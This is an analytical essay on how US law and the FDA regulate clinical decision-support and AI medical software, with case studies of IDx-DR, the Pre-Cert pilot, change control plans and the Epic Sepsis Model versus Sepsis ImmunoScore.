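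Whether software meets the fourth criterion depends on how its score is built. A doctor can easily check a score that adds two points for age over 75 and three for low blood pressure. But if a score combines hundreds of variables, each with a small effect, a doctor may be unable to judge whether the total makes sense, even when the software lists every variable. The statute does not limit the number of variables, and Evans and Ossorio ask whether an understandable program may use fifty, ten, or five.

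The hardest of the four is a program that recommends treatments using a model learned from past patients. Suppose it predicts whether intensive care is likely to help a particular patient, and advises for or against admission. If it works from records and advises doctors, it could meet the first three criteria, so whether it counts as a device would depend almost entirely on whether the doctor can review the reasons for its advice. The model may have found a real pattern that has no medical explanation. Evans and Ossorio imagine a model that makes accurate predictions from the fact that cancer patients with green cars outlive those with red cars. A doctor could easily read that reason but would have no way to evaluate it. With some models, such as deep neural networks, nobody may be able to say which facts produced the advice.

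The FDA's first draft guidance on the new law, issued in December 2017, did not discuss machine learning. It confirmed that programs based on public material, such as guidelines and drug labels, could be exempt, and it said that a practitioner could not independently evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information. A company that kept its training data secret would therefore have trouble claiming the exemption. The draft did not address a company that opened its data to doctors but whose model they still could not follow.

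### What the maker intends and what a clinician can check

The best-known criticism of the fourth criterion comes from Evans and Ossorio, who noticed that the exemption covers software *intended* to let a professional review the basis of its advice, even if the software fails to do so. They write that the FDA usually relies on the maker's own statements to decide what the maker intends, and that evidence of customers using the product differently rarely changes the result. A company could therefore sell a program without review by stating on the label that doctors must verify each recommendation independently, even if no reasonable doctor could do so. A doctor who relied on the program anyway would be using it off-label, which is legal. If a patient were harmed, the doctor would generally be liable, not the company.

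Evans and Ossorio argue that the FDA need not believe a company that claims to intend the impossible, such as a seller who says that a pig is for flying. If the agency could show that a program was too opaque for its intended users to understand, it could reject the claimed intent. To do so, it would need a standard for what doctors can understand, or at least a procedure for judging it. The agency could ask experts on human psychology and explainable AI to list features that reviewers should look for, or it could require developers to show a panel of doctors some of the program's output and ask whether it made sense to them. The second idea seems better because it tests whether doctors can understand the program, which the exemption assumes they can.

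They also saw a danger in too strict a standard. If the FDA treated every complex program as unexplainable, simple electronic libraries would reach the market quickly while programs that learn from patients' outcomes waited for review. Developers would then have little reason to spend money making their models easier to understand.

The reply to this criticism is that patients are safer when a clinician can override a program, even if the law cannot guarantee that every override is well informed. Evans and Ossorio attribute this view to Congress, and suspect that most patients would want their own doctor involved. Doctors often have information that a program lacks. Evans defended the statute's line more firmly in her 2024 article. She argues that a doctor who can review a program's reasons remains in charge, so the program is part of medical practice, which the states and the profession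 oversee. A doctor cannot control an opaque program in this way, so the FDA should regulate it. She blamed the agency for sidestepping the question of whether doctors can understand these tools, and did not blame Congress for raising it.

This is a good reason to want an override, but it does not answer the original criticism that the law includes no check on whether a real one exists. An override can also do harm when a doctor dismisses a simple, correct alert, and Evans and Ossorio note that doctors widely disregard warnings on drug labels. Experiments could measure how often clinicians catch a program's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right, but Congress did not include such measurements in its test.

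### The power to take software back

Congress did leave the FDA a way to regulate an exempt program that turns out to be dangerous. It applies to patient records, data display and decision support, but not to administrative or wellness software. The FDA, acting for the Secretary of Health and Human Services, must first find that use of the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". In doing so it has to consider four things:

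- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to work as intended
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgment
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice
- who will use the software, and in what setting

The agency then publishes a proposed order in the Federal Register with its reasons and evidence, allows at least 30 days for comments, and either issues a final order or withdraws the proposal. A final order makes the software a device again.

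This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company may sell first and the FDA has to produce evidence of danger. Evans points out that without evidence either way, the software stays exempt. She thinks the First Amendment requires this, because a doctor's advice to a patient is speech and the government must justify restricting what informs it. But makers of exempt software do not have to report injuries, so the FDA must prove harm without its main source of information about harm. Hospitals may not be free to supply that information. Evans and Ossorio cite government findings that contracts for electronic health records often contained gag clauses, which kept customers from discussing safety problems openly.

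The FDA seems never to have used this power. Evans complained in 2024 that the agency had bypassed it by narrowing the exemption through guidance. The FDA's December 2024 list of documents interpreting the exclusions included four guidances and one rule, but no order reclaiming any software. The list does not prove that no such order exists, but an order would have to appear in the Federal Register, where lawyers for software companies would be unlikely to miss it.

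A separate clause preserves the FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the high-risk class. A broad reading of it would let the agency regulate the most dangerous programs without any of these steps, and might have addressed Pallone's worry about software that sustains life. But that reading makes it hard to see why Congress wrote the steps at all, and Congress did not explain in the statute how the two provisions fit together.

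### The reports on exempt software

Congress also required a public report every two years on the benefits and risks of the software it had exempted. The first, the FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), found more benefits than risks. For decision support, this conclusion rested on five papers, one report of a malfunction, and six interviews that covered all five kinds of exempted software. Four of the interviews were with companies, including the records vendor Cerner and the device maker Philips. The other two were with a health-technology association and a federal office that promotes health information technology, and none was with a patient group or a hospital.

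The papers also provided little evidence. Two used computer analysis to find drug combinations that might cause or prevent side effects. A third found that staff discussed guidelines more when they used an electronic tool for ward rounds in pediatric intensive care, and a fourth found that pharmacists completed more medication reviews with a commercial program. The last concerned alerts that doctors override. None of these findings, as the FDA presented them, showed that patients did better. The malfunction was more concrete, because a dosage calculator had used the wrong date of birth and could have given a patient the wrong dose.

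The FDA acknowledged some of these limits. It included studies regardless of their quality. It counted only evidence published in the roughly nineteen months between the Act's passage and July 2018, reasoning that older evidence had already informed the law. It also said that the full range of exempt products was unknown.

The fourth report, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), drew on many more studies and again found more benefits than risks. Some measured outcomes that matter to patients. Smokers were more likely to quit if their clinicians used a prompt about smoking. A reminder about when to test urine reduced both testing and the use of antibiotics for urinary infections. A tool that showed doctors pictures of conditions resembling cellulitis, a skin infection, was followed by fewer hospital admissions among the patients of doctors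 who used it, but few doctors did, and those who chose to may have differed from the rest. A program that promoted drugs to prevent HIV led to more counseling but no more prescriptions. The FDA again included studies regardless of quality, and some of the products also had functions that it regulates as devices.

The agency still had little evidence of harm from decision support. It had three malfunction reports from two years, none of which described an injury. In one, a program sent the wrong identifier for a medication, so the order check was wrong. In another, the software failed to warn that a scanned drug was the immediate-release version when the order was for extended release, or the reverse. The third involved a drug-allergy alert, a tool that easily meets all four criteria. The program did not recognize some allergies when staff entered them under a certain code, so doctors never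 saw some warnings and could not review the reasons for them.

The low count of three reports in two years, in a country with thousands of hospitals, mostly reflects how few people report. The FDA acknowledged that adverse events may be underrepresented because nobody is required to report them for this software. The reports are therefore decent evidence that some simple prompts and reminders work, but they show almost nothing about how often exempt software hurts people. They could hardly support an order to recall a dangerous program.

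The next report is due in December 2026. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the FDA asked the public for comments by August 13, including on real-world experience with patient safety, training and alert fatigue. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, replied on the last day with *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026). It wrote that hospitals had seen decision support improve quality, safety and efficiency, but gave no figures, studies or cases of failure. In January 2026 the FDA had said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt programs that offer only one recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate. The association's main request was to make this policy permanent in law.

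The association also asked the FDA to keep updating its guidance for generative AI, which it said brought problems that device rules did not fully address, such as invented answers and declining accuracy over time. It wanted more caution on wellness apps too. The FDA's 2026 policy lets such an app suggest seeing a clinician about a reading, as long as it does not call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or name a disease. The association objected that neither the consumer nor the clinician would know what to do with the suggestion, because the app could not give the reasons for it.

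## 2017 to 2024: machine-learning devices meet a review built for hardware

The 2016 exemption left AI programs that read scans, heart rhythms or photographs of the eye under device law. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of authorized AI-enabled devices as of the September 4, 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology.

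Nearly all of these devices took the 510(k) route. When the list had 1,247 entries in 2025, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Of the 903 devices listed by August 2024, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 had come through De Novo classification, according to a study reported by RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals. That leaves at most four for premarket approval.

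The FDA's list of AI devices is a poor measure of how much AI doctors use. Carey notes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its summaries, so the list can miss some. Programs that meet the 2016 exemption never appear on it, which is probably part of why radiology dominates the list.

FDA review of machine-learning devices takes months. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 devices authorized in 2024. Radiology devices made up 74%, cardiovascular devices 6.5% and neurology devices 6%. FDA Law Blog counts 253 authorizations that year, so the sample seems incomplete. The table shows the sample's review times and the standard fees the FDA charged in fiscal year 2024. Small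 businesses paid a quarter of these fees.

| Route | Devices in the 2024 sample | Median days from submission to decision | Standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 159 | 151 | $21,760 |
| De Novo | 9 | 372 | $145,068 |
| Premarket approval | 0 | none | $483,560 |

Individual reviews lasted from 23 to 887 days, including the time companies spent answering the FDA's questions. The fee is likely to be a minor expense for a company that has to run a clinical trial.

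### IDx-DR, a test that gives its own answer

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose some or all of their sight to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. IDx, an Iowa company, built IDx-DR, a program that a primary care clinic could run without an eye specialist. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the program reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if not, the patient should repeat the test in a year. The program can also reject the photographs as too poor to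 judge.

According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, IDx's device was the first the FDA had authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. IDx therefore had no suitable predicate and filed a De Novo request on January 12, 2018. The FDA had given the device "breakthrough" status, which Congress created for promising devices in the same 2016 Act that exempted decision support. The agency granted the request on April 11, 89 days after it was filed.

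IDx's main evidence was a trial at ten primary care sites, with 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. After the program gave its result, a professional photographer took a much fuller set of images of the same patient with a different camera. Three expert readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the program's result, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging the program. IDx had locked the program before the trial, so it could not change while the trial was running.

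The company and the FDA had agreed on goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The program caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged every patient with the more advanced grades of retinopathy. The program met both goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, began at about 82%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

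The trial was also a harder test than a laboratory comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues, some of them affiliated with IDx, report that a nearly identical program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. They attribute the drop partly to the experts' better images in the trial and partly to a design that left less room for picking convenient patients. They also note that in three earlier studies, eye doctors who examined the retina directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

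These figures exclude 40 of the 892 patients who completed the trial because they had no expert grading, and another 33 because the program could not use their photographs. If the program had been wrong about every patient without a grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Ten of the 33 patients with unusable photographs had the disease, so a clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would miss sick people. The label tells clinics to retest or refer patients who get no result.

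The IDx-DR trial measured how often the program agreed with experts, not whether the patients it screened kept more of their sight. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on the consultancy Innolitics' website as *IDx-DR*, the agency filled this gap by reasoning that earlier detection can lead to earlier treatment. It also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a patient whom the program misses will have other chances to be diagnosed, at repeat screenings and at the yearly eye exam. But the program's main selling point was that it could reach the many patients who skip that exam. Those patients gain the most from a test at their ordinary clinic, and they are also the least likely to have a missed case caught later.

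With the grant, the FDA created a new class II device type, "retinal diagnostic software device", and set special controls for every later product of the type. The maker must:

- describe its algorithms in full and analyze what could go wrong
- supply clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, including how results vary with the operator and the camera
- provide a training program and test whether it works
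- write a protocol that defines how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- state the accuracy figures, with confidence intervals, on the label, and warn that the program screens for nothing else

### What later products inherited

A company that uses IDx-DR as its predicate gets the same device class and special controls, but it cannot simply rely on the IDx trial. AEYE Health named IDx-DR as the predicate for its eye test, AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reproduces the summary of a new trial with 531 patients at eight sites, seven in the United States and one in Israel. As in the IDx trial, novices took the photographs and an independent center graded professional images. The program detected the disease in 53 of the 57 patients who had it, a small sample, and correctly ruled it out in 370 of the 405 who did not.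 The lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 83.3%, above AEYE's goal of 82%, which was lower than IDx's goal.

Only 60% of AEYE-DS's positive results were correct, against 73% for IDx-DR, even though AEYE-DS had the better specificity. About 12% of the patients in AEYE's trial had the disease, compared with 24% in IDx's, partly because IDx had recruited patients with high blood sugar. At a prevalence of 12%, IDx-DR's positive predictive value would fall to about 54%. A buyer who compared the two labels without knowing this would probably conclude, wrongly, that IDx-DR was better on that measure.

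In this case the predicate chain worked well. The FDA had written a requirement for clinical data into the controls, and the next company met it with data from its own patients. AEYE later ran more trials, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with over 1,200 patients in total.

New versions of the same product rely more on earlier evidence. The FDA cleared an update of IDx-DR in June 2021 based on the 2018 trial, without new clinical data. A year later it cleared version 2.3, which had a new component for judging photograph quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the manufacturer ran the new version on the stored photographs of 850 participants from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, against 87.4% for the old version, and specificity also rose slightly. The maker of EyeArt,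 another eye test, did much the same in 2023 with data from 655 earlier participants.

Testing new software on old photographs is inexpensive and a fair way to compare two versions of a diagnostic program. It is a weaker test of a component that judges image quality, because that component tells the operator when to take another picture. A different version would have led to different pictures, and the stored ones cannot show what those would have looked like.

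A chain of predicates can also fail to show that a device works. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test that the FDA cleared in 2008 to identify where a tumor began. Its predicate was software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a kit that screens for illicit drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but evidence about detecting drugs could not show whether the 2008 test recognized cancers.

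AI products have similar gaps in their predicate chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had a direct predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. Almarie and colleagues found that 50 of the 141 distinct predicates behind the 2024 devices did not use AI. Of the 141, 137 had themselves reached the market through 510(k) and only four through De Novo. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 study of AI for intensive care, found a few products whose predicates were meant for other conditions, body parts or kinds of image.

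A product with a distant predicate may still be good, because special controls can require good testing. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines which controls apply and what information the FDA needs to judge equivalence. The strictness of those controls therefore matters most, and it varies a lot between device types. The audits of 2025 and 2026 examined the quality of the evidence behind cleared devices.

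### Why software strains the system

Most machine-learning devices do not keep learning once they are on sale. The maker trains a new version, locks it and ships it. If the change is significant, the maker needs a new clearance before releasing it. The company behind IDx-DR dated its submission for version 2.3 September 21, 2021, and received clearance on June 17, 2022. During those nine months, clinics kept using the older component for judging photographs. The new one was only slightly different, so the delay probably did little harm, but a similar delay would matter more if the old version had a serious fault.

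A software product may also contain many functions. IDx-DR has two, one that checks the photographs and one that looks for disease, and the first can change while the second stays the same. A hospital might buy a single package that looks for bleeding in the brain, collapsed lungs and broken bones. Each task needs its own test patients and its own standard for the correct diagnosis, and good results on one are no evidence about the others. Almarie and colleagues found a predicate for 155 of the 2024 devices. Of these, 29 cited more than one predicate, and 50 also cited other products to support a technical comparison.

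The FDA itself complained that device classes are rigid and that their requirements are hard to amend when new information comes in.

### The Pre-Cert pilot: vetting companies

In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot program called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, to find out whether it could examine the company first and the product less. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out the planned steps:

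1. The FDA appraises the company's quality and "organizational excellence".
2. It decides whether a particular product needs premarket review at all.
3. If so, the product goes through a streamlined review.
4. The company then monitors how the product performs in real use.

A firm with a strong record might therefore have sold a low-risk app without any review of the app itself. The idea has some logic, since much of what a company submits with each product describes its general process for writing and testing code. If the FDA checked that process once, it would not need to read about it for every product.

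The FDA's precertification pilot enrolled only nine companies. According to the agency's closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), this was because a federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions. In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith challenged the FDA's authority to run the program. According to an opinion article, Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Precertification*, the agency responded by tying the pilot to De Novo requests, which weakened it, and few products qualified.

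The De Novo route also caused a legal problem. Special controls designed for a vetted company would have applied to every later competitor, including firms the FDA had never appraised, because the agency could not limit the controls to participants. It also could not require participants to hand over information beyond what existing law required. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its current authority and that a new system would need an act of Congress.

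The law was not the only obstacle. The FDA had begun its appraisals of companies without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. Short summaries of the appraisals left reviewers with more questions. The agency collected 250 measures of company performance in nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. Most importantly, it found that for moderate-risk devices as a whole, an appraisal could not replace a review of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. New legislation would have removed the legal barriers but not this one, because a company with excellent engineers can still build a program that reads X-rays badly.

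The pilot was also based on the assumption that good processes produce safe software. That is plausible, but to test it the FDA would have had to compare products from highly rated and poorly rated companies, which was not possible with nine volunteers that had few products between them.

### Change plans: authorizing updates in advance

The second repair, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), was more modest and got further. It lets a manufacturer make changes that the FDA has authorized in advance. Congress wrote these plans into statute in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023, issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. As the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled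 Devices*, a manufacturer can use such a plan after a 510(k) clearance, a De Novo grant or a premarket approval.

The protocol the FDA required for IDx-DR was a partial forerunner of the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). It defined when a change was big enough to need a new 510(k). A PCCP goes further by letting the company make some of those changes without one.

For example, a program from Caption Health uses ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared the program when the company submitted it again in September 2022 with a plan for changing it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* records that the company submitted no new performance tests. The plan covers four kinds of change: training on more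 data, using additional views of the heart, improving how the software runs its algorithms, and making it faster.

Before releasing a new version, Caption Health has to test it on separate data. The plan sets a minimum share of new cases in each test set and limits how often the company may use the same set for the same purpose, so that it can't keep adjusting the program until it happens to pass. The new version's estimates must have a typical error (root mean square deviation) of no more than 9.2 percentage points compared with those of expert cardiologists. Estimates from any new view of the heart alone must have an error below 11.024 points. The plan covers only versions that pass. When one does, the company releases it, tells all its customers and updates the manual with the new performance figures.

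In the original study of 186 patients, the program's typical error was 7.2 points. The plan's limit, based on the original goal for clearance, is 9.2 points, so a retrained version could become noticeably worse and still meet it. Customers would not expect such a decline from an update. The FDA's summary lists only the key criteria, though, and others may prevent the decline.

The FDA granted Caption Health's request in February 2023, after 149 days, and created a new device type for programs of this kind that have a change plan. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) added the type to the Code of Federal Regulations only in June 2026, but other companies could use the device as a predicate before then.

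Uptake has been slow. Almarie and colleagues found change plans in 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 (17%) and suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. A plan also works only for changes that a company can describe and test in advance, which is much harder for generative AI.

### Computer-aided detection and the attempts to exempt it

While the FDA was looking for ways to handle updates, it also eased review of an older kind of program, computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious places on an image for a radiologist to examine. For years the FDA kept this software in class III, so each product needed premarket approval. In January 2020 the agency moved to class II the programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. Makers could now use the 510(k) route, with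 special controls in place of premarket approval. By then the FDA had reviewed such products for about two decades and judged that it knew enough to write the controls.

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to exempt more than 80 types of device from 510(k) review, including several kinds of radiology AI. The department's justification relied heavily on the small number of injury reports. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April.

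Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, tried again with a petition in October 2025. It would have let a manufacturer that already had a 510(k) clearance sell further detection, diagnosis and triage software without review if it met conditions on monitoring, transparency and training. (Triage software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue.) In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It blamed regulation for the low figure. That may be part of the explanation, but hospitals already had many products to choose from, since the FDA had cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone.

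Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, wrote that the existing system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, and suggested that manufacturers use change plans instead.

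The FDA's reasons, as Carey reports them, were close to the lesson of Pre-Cert. A clearance shows that one product met the standard, but it is weak evidence that the company's next product will. The FDA had looked at all the 510(k) submissions under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis over several years and found that it had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had an authorized product of this kind. This is the best evidence in the dispute because it suggests that review regularly catches weak testing by experienced firms. It does not show how many of the products would have harmed patients, since a hold can also mean that the paperwork was incomplete or a study was badly described.

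The petition had also claimed that radiologists would easily notice a program's errors because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell before a biopsy whether the program has found a cancer or raised a false alarm. Congress had exempted other decision support partly because a professional could review the basis for its advice, but here even a specialist looking at the image might be unable to tell whether the advice was right.

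## 2021 to 2024: sepsis prediction models and the FDA's narrower reading of the exemption

While the makers of image-reading programs were running trials for the FDA, hundreds of US hospitals were using a prediction tool the agency had never reviewed. Epic Systems, which sells one of the country's most widely used electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. It leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and studies have linked each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The model calculated a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

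In 2018 Epic could plausibly argue that its sepsis model was exempt, because the model used data from the patient record, not images, and advised health professionals. Nobody had settled whether a risk score met the rest of the statutory test, and the FDA's only guidance on the exemption was a draft.

### What the alarms were worth

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of these hospitalizations.

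Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning there was a 63% chance that it gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and had reported 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers.

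The researchers also counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Patient Safety Solutions called these results "less than stellar". Of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 developed sepsis and 159 did not. It missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.

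Flagging 181 patients at random would have caught about 12 of the 66, so the model did better than chance. But doctors had already noticed many of the patients it found. An alarm could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 of them in the whole study, about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before turning on the alerts. But a different threshold could not have improved the area under the curve, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Hospitals also could not retrain the first version on their own patients, because its coefficients were fixed.

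The other disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Timing matters a lot for such a tool, partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the model can appear to predict what the doctor already suspected.

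Results at other hospitals differed from Michigan's. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the area under the curve in outside evaluations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had promised. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), one of several studies that later researchers cite for the model's poor performance. A hospital that bought the model could not know where in that range its own results would fall without testing it.

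### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the simple formula with a large set of decision trees, trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and let each hospital train the model further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest outside test so far, covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

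The new version was better everywhere, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The advantage held when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so the model was no longer just reflecting the doctor's suspicions.

It still raised many false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the table converts their figures to patients per 1,000. The first row comes from the 2021 study, which used a different definition of sepsis and a different threshold, so it is only a rough comparison.

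| Version and site | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 | 12% |
| Revised, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | about 165 | 13% |
| Revised, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | about 110 | 26% |
| Revised, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 14 | about 65 | 25% |
| Revised, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | about 45 | 20% |

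These numbers count each patient once, but staff see repeated scores for each patient. Over a 12-hour horizon, they would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who was about to develop sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so an alarm could perform very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold.

The 60% is also a little high. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan these patients were 30% of sepsis cases, and if they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% there. Wong and colleagues add that the alerts were already live during the study. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's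 definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have made some of the model's predictions count as correct. Because sepsis rates did not change when the new version came in, they think this effect was small.

Epic improved the model after outside researchers published its failures, though the FDA did not require it to. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised one.

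### Sepsis ImmunoScore

The first AI tool for sepsis that the FDA authorized was Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. Prenosis filed a De Novo request in May 2023, and the FDA (2024) granted it 333 days later, on April 2, 2024.

The product does a narrower job than Epic's. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture requests the score as they would a lab test. The program combines up to 22 facts, including vital signs, routine blood tests and two markers of inflammation, and puts the patient into one of four risk categories. It shows which facts raised or lowered the score. The label states that hospitals should not use it for continuous monitoring or alerts.

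Prenosis developed the program on records from 2,366 patients, adjusted it on another 366, locked it, and then tested it on 746 patients at three hospitals. Panels of three physicians read each patient's chart without seeing the score and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The FDA would have preferred physicians from other hospitals, so the company had outside physicians reread 70 of the charts, and they agreed with the original decision on 68.

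The area under the curve was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.86. The goal was 0.75. The results by category, from the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, are easier for a doctor to use:

| Category | Patients | Had sepsis within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3% | 0% |
| Medium | 157 | 13% | 2% |
| High | 276 | 37% | 9% |
| Very high | 33 | 70% | 18% |

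The FDA was concerned that seven patients with sepsis fell in the low category, since a low score could delay treatment. The agency accepted the risk because these patients were less sick than the others with sepsis and none died.

The evidence has weaknesses. The categories cover only 698 of the 746 patients and omit 13 who had sepsis. The summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of those used for training and tuning, but its tables list two of them as sources of tuning patients. Only the Boston hospital, which supplied about half the test group, was entirely new to the program. The study did not test whether patients did better when doctors saw the score. In the published validation, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues mention better outcomes only as a possibility.

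The FDA also set special controls for every later product of this type. A maker has to test on representative patients, justify its definition of sepsis, report results by subgroup, and show that users can interpret the output safely. After the product goes on sale, the maker has to keep checking how well it performs in real use and tell users the current results. Epic had no such duty to the hospitals still running its first version in 2025.

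### What the two products can tell us about review

If a hospital treated ImmunoScore's two upper categories as alarms, about 40% of the alarms would be right, compared with 12% for Epic's original model. But doctors already suspected sepsis in all the patients in ImmunoScore's results, which is why as many as 22% had it. In a population like the one at Michigan, where 7% had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 15%. ImmunoScore's area under the curve is also no higher than the revised Epic model's, although separating septic patients from others who also look septic is probably the harder task.

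The comparison does not show that FDA review produces more accurate software, because it involves only one product on each side and the two do different jobs. The studies also do not show that either product saves lives.

Before its first sale, Prenosis had to produce an independent test that counted missed cases. Epic's customers got a comparable test about three years after the model's release, and only because researchers at one of the hospitals ran it. This difference in what buyers could know seems to me the strongest argument for review in the sepsis story.

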